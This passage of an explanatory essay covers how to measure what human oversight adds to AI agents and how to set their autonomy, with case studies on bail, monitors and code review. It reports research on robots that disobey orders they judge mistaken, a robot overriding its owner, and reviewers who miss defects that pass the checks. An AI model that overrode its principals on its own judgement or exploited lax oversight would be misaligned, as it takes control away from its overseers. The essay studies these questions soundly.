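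If it isn't practical to randomly assign individual runs to human review, a company can introduce review in one department at a time. Suppose the success rate rises from 76% to 86% in the first department when review starts, and from 70% to 74% over the same months in a department that doesn't have review yet. The estimated effect of review is 10 − 4 = 6 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that improved both departments equally, such as a better model, but it assumes that the first department would also have gained 4 points without review. This assumption is doubtful if the company started with the department that had just had its worst month, because a better month was likely to follow anyway.

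Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) note in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that researchers have studied court algorithms through such staggered introductions. Others have used a threshold in an algorithm's scores. If people review every action with a risk score of 50 or more, a company can compare the actions that scored 49 with those that scored 50. This comparison is valid only if nothing else changes at the threshold, and the result applies only to actions with scores close to it.

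Adjusting for difficulty requires no change to how people work. An analyst compares aided and unaided runs within each level of difficulty, then averages the differences, weighting each by the number of runs at that level. In the example this gives 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 points, which is the true effect. The analyst has to assume that the records include everything that both prompts people to step in and affects success. If people had picked out the hardest of the hard runs, those 180 runs might have succeeded only 10% of the time without help. Help would then have raised their success rate by 30 points instead of 20, but the analyst could not tell this from the records.

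The adjustment also needs enough aided and unaided runs at every difficulty level. Only 20 hard runs were unaided, so the 95% interval for the gain on hard runs is about 1 to 39 points. The difficulty rating has to reflect how hard the task was before anyone stepped in. A rater who reads the finished transcript may rate a run as easy because a well-timed correction made it short.

With software agents, unlike patients or fires, the same case can be repeated without help. The system saves the complete state of a run when a person steps in, and copies of the agents later continue from that point without the person. Difficulty is therefore the same with and without help. Only the 260 aided runs need repeating. In the example, about 108 of them would succeed without help, compared with 148 with it, which again gives a difference of 40.

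The saved state has to include the files, each agent's history, undelivered messages between agents and the condition of outside systems. The copies must not send real emails or payments, so the company needs a realistic simulation of everything the agents can act on. It also has to decide what a copy does when nobody answers its question. Results will vary by chance between copies, so reruns show how often the agents would have succeeded from that point, whereas formal counterfactual models are meant to estimate what would have happened in that particular run. Reruns also leave out what the person could have done elsewhere with the time.

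### When nobody sees the outcome

These methods require knowing whether each run succeeded, but sometimes the human's decision makes that impossible. For example, when a judge demands cash bail, nobody learns whether the arrested person would have committed a crime if released without it. This is called the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael, Imai and their co-authors developed a way to compare a human alone, a human with AI and an AI alone despite this problem.

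The method needs either a trial that randomly decides, for each case, whether the human sees the AI's recommendation, or records of everything that influenced whether the human saw it. The recommendation must affect the outcome only through the human's decision, so a judge, for example, must not tell arrested people what the AI advised. Seeing a recommendation in one case must also not change decisions in later cases.

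The method counts two kinds of error. A false negative is a person whom the judge released without bail and who then offended. A false positive is a person who had to post bail but would not have offended without it. The total loss is

false negatives + ℓ × false positives

where ℓ is how bad an unnecessary bail order is compared with a release that ends in an offence. The records contain every false negative but no false positives.

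The change in false positives can still be calculated. Random assignment puts about the same number of harmless people in both groups, and every harmless person either gets released or has to post bail. If the judge releases 30 more harmless people with the AI's help, 30 fewer must have received unnecessary bail orders. With invented figures for 1,000 cases in each group:

| Case | Judge alone | Judge with AI | Change |
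|---|---|---|---|
| Released, no offence | 560 | 590 | +30 |
| Released, offence | 140 | 130 | −10 |
| Bail, would not have offended | unknown | unknown | −30 |
| Bail, would have offended | unknown | unknown | +10 |

The AI's help prevents 40 errors per 1,000 cases, although the total number of errors in either group is unknown. The trial therefore measures augmentation with no error except sampling error.

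Court records give only a range for how accurate the AI would be alone. When the AI and the judge agree, they are right or wrong together, so those cases don't show which is more accurate. When the AI recommends bail and the judge releases the person, the outcome is on record. When the AI recommends release and the judge requires bail, nobody knows whether the person would have offended if released. The range therefore runs from the AI being wrong in all of these last cases, if everyone would have offended, to being right in all of them, if no one would have.

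In the Wisconsin trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, such cases made up 9.4% of those the judge decided without a recommendation. If both kinds of error count equally, each such case could mean one fewer error for the judge or one fewer for the AI, so that group's records alone leave a range 18.8 percentage points wide for the difference in their error rates. The researchers narrow this range using the other group's outcomes and each case's characteristics. But the effect of human involvement, which is the difference in performance between the AI with a human and the AI alone, can only be estimated as a range unless the trial adds a group in which the AI decides.

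The researchers analysed 1,891 first arrests in Dane County. The recommendation came from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often, but did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions.

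Using the formula alone would have led to unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge's decisions did. For new violent crime, the formula's error rate was significantly higher than the judge's even at the end of the range most favourable to the formula. The researchers tried values of ℓ from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the evidence favoured using the formula alone. In this court, then, the judge made better decisions than the formula would have alone, and the formula did little to improve the judge's decisions.

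Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases and present the findings as an illustration. They also define a correct decision only by what the person would do if released without bail, although ordering bail does not help if the person would offend even after posting it. The method needs only an AI's recommendation for each recorded case, so the researchers could also test Llama 3, a 2024 language model that had played no part in the trial. It too would have ordered unnecessary bail more often than the judge. Anyone with the records could repeat the test with a current model.

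Reviewing agents creates the same gap. When a reviewer blocks an agent's action, nobody sees what the action would have done. Without the reviewer, every action would go ahead. If the reviewer blocks 5% of actions, and blocking a harmless action counts as an error, review could lower the error rate by as much as 5 percentage points, if every blocked action was harmful, or raise it by as much as 5, if none was. Running a random sample of the blocked actions in an isolated copy of the system would narrow that range.

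### What developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their own measurements of how their staff or customers supervise agents. Both companies used AI models to classify the records.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers the coding agents that its researchers use. A classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed for it. Success rates generally rose between January and July. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and more complex tasks needed more steering.

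The intervention rate measures how much people were involved. Suppose they intervened in 55 of every 100 successful tasks. The agents alone would have completed 45 of those 100 tasks if every intervention was essential, and all 100 if none was. The intervention rate can't narrow that range, because it counts a correction the task depended on the same way as a change made to suit someone's taste.

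Multiplying the success rate by the share of successes that had no help gives the share of all tasks that succeeded without help. With an invented success rate of 60%, this would be 0.60 × 0.45, or 27%. The agents alone would have succeeded on at least this share of the same tasks, since they would have completed some of the assisted tasks anyway. The figure is a poor measure of progress because it can stay flat while the agents improve, if researchers become quicker to interrupt. OpenAI could estimate the effect of help by taking a random sample of the assisted tasks, both successes and failures, and rerunning them without help from the moment someone first stepped in.

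Anthropic's autonomy study reports that between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This doesn't establish that fewer interventions caused more success, because the models and the users' skill may both have improved over those months, and the tasks may have changed. The two figures also cover different work, since the first is an average over all sessions and the second applies only to the hardest tasks.

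How much involvement a researcher finds also depends on which kind they count. New users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but the product requires approval by default, so some of the change may come from users discovering the setting that turns it off. Neither trend shows whether experienced users prevent more mistakes.

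Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduces its newest measure, an index of how much of the company's own research AI performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which the research institute Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

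To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Claude investigated how staff and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

The index measures how much people are involved. It shows that they direct the work less closely than they did in February, but not whether the results are better or worse as a result. Even with a perfect adjustment for difficulty, it couldn't provide the total effect of involvement, because there are no runs at AL5, where agents work alone, to compare with. At most, an analyst could estimate the marginal effect of closer direction by comparing AL3 with AL4.

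Anthropic also published figures on oversight, which Mint reported. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed around 50 of the most urgent to people. These cases were chosen because they were the most worrying, so comparing them with the rest would repeat the error of the opening example and make human review look dangerous. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor these measurements.

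### The human contribution inside measures of AI ability

Developers also use such records to estimate what the AI itself can do. For its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) has Claude answer questions about anonymised conversations, such as how complex the task was, how much autonomy the user gave the AI and whether the work succeeded. The company can use answers like these to estimate the length of the longest tasks that Claude completes in real use.

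Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, point out that such a measure implicitly describes a human and an AI working together, because the user picks tasks that suit the AI, corrects its output, solves some parts without it and steers the work over several turns.

Human involvement here includes correcting and steering an agent while it works, but not choosing its tasks beforehand. In a hypothetical company with equal numbers of two types of task, an agent working alone would complete 70% of one type and 20% of the other, or 45% overall. Staff give the agent only the first type and correct it as it works, and it completes 85% of those tasks. Of the 40-point difference, 25 points (70 − 45) come from choosing suitable tasks and 15 (85 − 70) from helping during the work.

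Using the 85% as the agents-alone baseline would show no effect, because that rate already includes the human's help. Subtracting a benchmark score of 45%, measured on all kinds of task, would credit human involvement with 40 points. Finding the correct effect of 15 points requires running the agent alone on the tasks that people actually gave it.

Kulveit and colleagues still recommend testing AI alone for quick screening, followed by tests with simulated people and, before deployment, trials with real ones. They mainly object that researchers too often treat performance without a human as the only result worth measuring. Usage records have the opposite weakness, since nearly every success in them includes some human contribution.

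## Using the measurements to choose how much autonomy agents get

An estimated effect doesn't settle who should decide, because it leaves out what a mistake costs and what the person's help costs. An organisation can combine these in a rule that it applies separately to each type of decision. The human gets control if

stakes × gain in quality > cost of delay + cost of attention

The stakes are the loss from a wrong decision. The gain in quality is how much human control lowers the probability of a wrong decision. Both costs are averages per decision.

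### Two decisions at an online shop

Suppose that a team of agents runs an online shop, where it edits product pages and deletes old customer records. With invented figures, the rule gives opposite answers for the two tasks:

| | Editing a page | Deleting records |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a mistake | €50 | €20,000 |
| Error rate, agents decide | 10% | 2% |
| Error rate, human decides | 4% | 1% |
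| Stakes × gain in quality | €3 | €200 |
| Cost of delay | €2 | €30 |
| Cost of attention | €4 | €20 |
| Net value of human control | −€3 | +€150 |

The shop should leave page edits to the agents and have a person decide deletions, even though a person prevents six mistakes per 100 edits and only one per 100 deletions.

For page edits, more evidence about the person can't change the decision. Human control costs €6 per edit, and even someone who never made a mistake would save only €5 (10% of the €50 an error costs). For deletions, human control costs €50 and an error costs €20,000, so control is worthwhile if it lowers the error rate by more than 0.25 percentage points. If earlier trials put the reduction between 0.5 and 1.5 points, the whole range is above that threshold, so the person should keep control and another trial wouldn't change the decision.

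Suppose the shop knows much less, and the person is as likely to catch every mistake as to catch none. The expected gain is still one point, and human control is still worth €150 per deletion on average, but its actual value is either €350 or −€50. If the shop knew which, it would keep the person in the first case and remove them in the second, for an average of €175. Perfect information is therefore worth €25 per deletion. The shop should pay at most €10,000 for it if 400 deletions remain before it replaces its agents, and at most €1,000 if 40 remain. A real trial is worth less because it leaves some doubt.

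The shop can keep the trial small by planting known mistakes in the deletion lists. Twenty are enough to distinguish a person who catches nearly all of them from one who catches nearly none, whereas agents with a 2% error rate would make 20 mistakes in about 1,000 deletions. However, planted mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones, and an expert has to judge the results. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) treats these expert judgements as necessary for safe delegation. It derives how many evaluations are enough to control the error rate among answers released without review, along with a lower bound on the human effort required.

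### Telling the cases apart

The shop's table has one average gain for each type of decision, but the gain can vary widely between cases. In DEFACTO, it changed sign with team size. It also depends on the person, the task and perhaps the moment, as Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues found in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). In their study, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the supplied checks but broke one of the requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

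Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%. The rate also varied by task, from 8% to 75%. Right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects. When a task with correct code came between the visible failure and the silent defect, they fixed one of 11. Only six people contributed those 11 tasks, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

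When the gain varies this much, an arrangement that adapts can beat a fixed one, but only if the system identifies which cases need a person accurately enough. Suppose that human control adds 10 points in half of the cases and subtracts 6 in the other half. Always involving the person gains 2 points on average, and involving them only where they help gains 5. If the system classifies a share s of the cases correctly, the average gain is 5s − 3(1 − s), or 8s − 3. At 55% accuracy that is 1.4 points, less than the 2 from always involving the person. Adapting does better only above 62.5% accuracy, before counting the resources that classification uses.

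Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, used agents' stated confidence to do this sorting. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. A policy accepts every answer above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. Its reliability is then

share accepted × accuracy on those + share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy on those

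The researchers look for the threshold that meets an accuracy target with the least human review, then test it on cases they haven't used before. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 29.6%, probably because Sonnet 5's confidence better indicated which answers were wrong.

These figures assume a certain level of accuracy from clinicians. If a policy accepts 70% of answers and 75% of those are right, reviewers must be right on about 78% of the rest to reach the target, and the rest may be unusually hard. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend reporting this break-even accuracy, which an organisation can compare with its own staff's accuracy.

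*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) studies people who decide whether to hand a choice to a machine without reviewing its decision. For example, a driver might be right 80% of the time on each of two kinds of road but be unable to tell them apart. A car that is right 95% of the time on one kind and 60% on the other averages 77.5%, so the driver is better off never handing over control. A car that is right 85% of the time on both is more useful, although it never reaches 95%.

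### Treating orders as evidence

The rule so far gives each decision either to the person or to the agents. An agent could also treat the person's order as evidence of what they want, and sometimes disobey it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses when this is better than obeying.

In their model, a person and a robot want the same result, but only the person knows what makes a result good. Each option has features, such as speed and noise, and its value is the sum of those features multiplied by the person's weights. In each round the person orders an option and the robot chooses whether to carry out the order. The person makes mistakes, and the probability of ordering option a is proportional to

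exp(value of a / β)

where a higher β means more mistakes. If two options are worth 3 and 1 and β is 2, the person orders the better one 73% of the time. A robot that always obeys loses 2 points in the other 27% of rounds, or 0.54 points per round.

Another robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and picks whatever option scores highest under its estimate. Milli and colleagues call its average gain over obedience the autonomy advantage:

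Δ = expected value of the robot's choice − expected value of the person's order

In the example, Δ can reach 0.54. It is the marginal effect of making orders binding, with the sign reversed.

Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best estimate never gives a negative Δ, and that Δ is positive overall unless the person always orders the best option. As the robot learns, it eventually follows an order only when the order is the best choice. There is more to gain when the person makes many mistakes, but the robot also learns more slowly because the orders are less informative.

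A wrong model of what people care about can erase the gain from autonomy. Suppose a delivery robot's model includes speed and energy use but not noise, and its owner orders it to take a slower street at night to avoid waking the neighbours. No weights on speed and energy would justify that order, so the robot treats it as a mistake and takes the main road. In simulations, robots that lacked some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary, but still gained from their autonomy and eventually reached the maximum gain.

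The researchers also tested a way to detect features missing from a robot's model. A robot that picks the weights that make the orders most likely will follow a single order whenever some set of weights could make that order the best choice. If it would often reject orders that it considers one at a time, its model probably lacks a feature. The robot in the test obeyed the first ten orders while it ran this check, and kept obeying if the check suggested a missing feature. It did better than a robot without the check when features were missing, and just as well when the model was complete.

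These experiments used programs in place of people, and each round was independent of the next. The programs made the kind of mistakes the model assumes, but real people's mistakes can be systematic. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

The decision rule therefore has to base the gain on results that people have judged. The delivery robot would calculate that ignoring its owner saved time and energy, and its own records would not include the noise.

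### Grounds for human control besides average performance

An arrangement can perform better on average and still occasionally fail very badly. Suppose waiting for a person's approval costs €5 per decision, while without approval one decision in 1,000 loses €4,000 and the rest cost nothing. The agents acting alone lose an average of €4 per decision, so they appear better. Chatrath and colleagues allow for this with an optional limit on severe losses, such as a limit on conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst cases. In the worst 1% of decisions, the average loss is €5 with approval and €400 without it, so a limit of €100 would rule out the agents acting alone.

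Such a limit is hard to estimate because even 1,000 runs without a disaster are compatible with a true disaster rate of three in 1,000. Tests on tasks with dangerous steps, such as those in HAS-Bench, can help.

Other decisions belong to people for moral or political reasons. A defendant may have a claim to a human judge even where a formula would make fewer errors, and citizens may want officials they can vote out to control the use of force. Laws already require human involvement in some automated decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, on human intervention, and Article 14 of its AI Act, on human oversight. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes rating what an agent can do separately from what it may do, so that ability informs the permitted level of autonomy but doesn't determine it. An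 organisation would reserve these decisions for people before applying the rule to the rest.

Somebody also has to be accountable for harmful decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. Removal value doesn't measure accountability. A doctor whose approval never changes a treatment has a removal value of zero, but may be the only person a patient can hold responsible.

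People who rarely act may lose the skill that made them worth consulting. The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study in which doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI assistance became routine. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists serious objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study covered only 19 doctors, and other measures of detection didn't fall significantly.

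A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before the period with AI and 27.2% after it. Given the uncertainty, the rate could have fallen to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss like the one in the earlier study. In both studies the doctors kept performing colonoscopies while the AI was on, which gave them more practice than someone gets from only approving agents' work.

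If skill does fade without practice, using the decision rule makes its estimates less accurate, because people make far fewer decisions and the gain from consulting them on the rest shrinks. An organisation could counter this by giving people a random sample of the decisions that the rule assigns to agents. This would keep them in practice, and the organisation could use their results to check whether the rule still holds.

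### Oversight in name only

All of these grounds assume that the person really exercises control. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having an overseer doesn't guarantee reliable oversight, and that current agents make reliable oversight harder. People who approve one request after another stop paying attention, and the agents produce more material than anyone can review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which oversight is effective only if it reduces the frequency and severity of harm, including harm the overseer introduces.

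The programming study shows how someone can fall short of this standard without noticing. In the 43 cases where participants failed to fix a silent defect and rated their confidence, they gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 (79%). They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it. A manager relying on their confidence would have learned almost nothing about which code was safe.

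Human involvement still improved the results on these tasks, because all 71 defects would have passed without it. The harm comes from treating approval as proof that the work is correct. Suppose a program has 100 defects and an automated test catches 60 of them. A reviewer who catches 39% of the remaining 40 leaves about 24. If the company drops the test because a person now approves everything, the reviewer misses 61, whereas the test alone would miss 40.

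Sánchez cites a trial in which physicians scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A rule that kept physicians in charge to improve accuracy would have lowered the score by 16 points. However, this was one trial on written cases with a model that is now old, and the physicians used GPT-4 as a tool rather than approving its answers.

The evidence on agents is limited too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on oversight for consisting mostly of artificial checking tasks and conceptual argument, and the programming study also used an artificial task. Its 36 participants had an average age of 25, and the task contained far more defects than most reviewers would expect.

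False assurance is a strong objection to keeping a person for safety without testing whether they catch errors. Planted errors can test that, and having people work without AI can test whether they have kept their skills. If the person is there for accountability, an organisation can check whether they had the time, information and authority to refuse. The claim that a judge should decide a defendant's case doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy, so no performance score can refute it. But a judge who signs whatever the software recommends isn't deciding the case, so nominal oversight doesn't meet this requirement either.

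### How estimates expire

An estimate describes particular people working with particular agents, and agents change quickly. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that experienced open-source developers took 20% longer with AI tools in METR's experiment of February to June 2025. In an experiment that began that August, METR estimated that returning developers were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. For new recruits the estimate was 4% faster, and the interval again included no effect. METR considers the later figures unreliable because developers and tasks with the most to gain may have dropped out. These figures measure augmentation, but an estimate of the effect of human involvement can go out of date just as fast.

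Upgrading the agents can weaken or strengthen the case for human control. Suppose a new model lowers the shop agents' error rate on deletions from 2% to 0.2%. If a mistake costs €20,000, even a perfect reviewer would then save only €40 per deletion, less than the €50 that review costs. But if the new agents can also delete the backups, a mistake might cost €200,000, and a perfect reviewer would save €400 per deletion.

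*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined how the division of control varies with a model's ability. A person and an AI model each controlled a figure in a small maze, and the team won when either figure reached the target. Only one figure could move per turn. The model saw the whole maze and decided whether to move its own figure or give the turn to the person, who saw only the nearby cells. Depending on the starting positions, the model's route was two moves shorter than the person's, the same length, or two moves longer.

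| Model | Mazes solved alone | First turn to the person: model closer | Equal | Person closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three models that could solve the maze usually involved the person when the person was closer, and almost never otherwise. Command R, a 2024 model, showed no such pattern.

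Who should lead depends on the model as well as on the starting positions. GPT 5.6 Sol never took a wrong step alone, so whoever is closer should lead. With Command R, only 53% of the directions it proposed led towards the target, so a person who can find the way should lead even from the farther start, because the longer route takes seven moves, within the limit of ten. A team that upgraded from Command R to GPT 5.6 Sol but still had the person always lead would choose the wrong leader whenever the model was closer.

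An agent's ability also affects whether it should allocate control. With equal routes, teams led by Command R finished 22.5% of their mazes, almost the same as the 22% it solved alone. The person could have contributed much more, but Command R decided when the person moved and often gave bad directions.

Li and colleagues present these results as an association. They tested four models, and four of the researchers played the human's part in all 480 games. They also warn against using the results to justify less human oversight where the consequences are serious.

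### What should trigger a new measurement

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes autonomy certificates, in which an outside body states the highest level of autonomy an agent may have. Each certificate applies to a given model, set of prompts and tools, and working environment. An organisation could treat its own estimates the same way and measure again when any of these changes. The human side of the team needs triggers too:

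| Trigger | What may have changed | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| New model, prompt or tool | Agents' error rate, size of possible losses | Agents alone on saved cases |
| More agents per person, or longer queues | Delay and quality of review | Waiting times and errors at the new team size |
| New reviewers, or months with few interventions | Human error rate | Share of planted errors caught |
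| New kinds of task or customer | Every term in the rule | A small randomised trial |
| A serious accident or near miss | Estimates of rare harm | Whether the safeguard would catch it again |

A fixed expiry date would cover changes that nobody notices. Chatrath and colleagues require a test on new cases after any change to the policy itself, because a policy adjusted until it passes the old cases may fail on others.

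After a model upgrade, the shop can first run the new agents alone on saved deletion lists to see whether it needs a trial with people. If the agents still make mistakes on 1% of the lists, having a person involved could still be worth the time, and the next step is a trial with planted mistakes. If they make none on about 1,200 lists, their error rate is probably below 0.25%, the level below which even a perfect reviewer isn't worth the time. The shop could then let the agents decide, as long as the law allows it and the shop could recover from the worst possible deletion.
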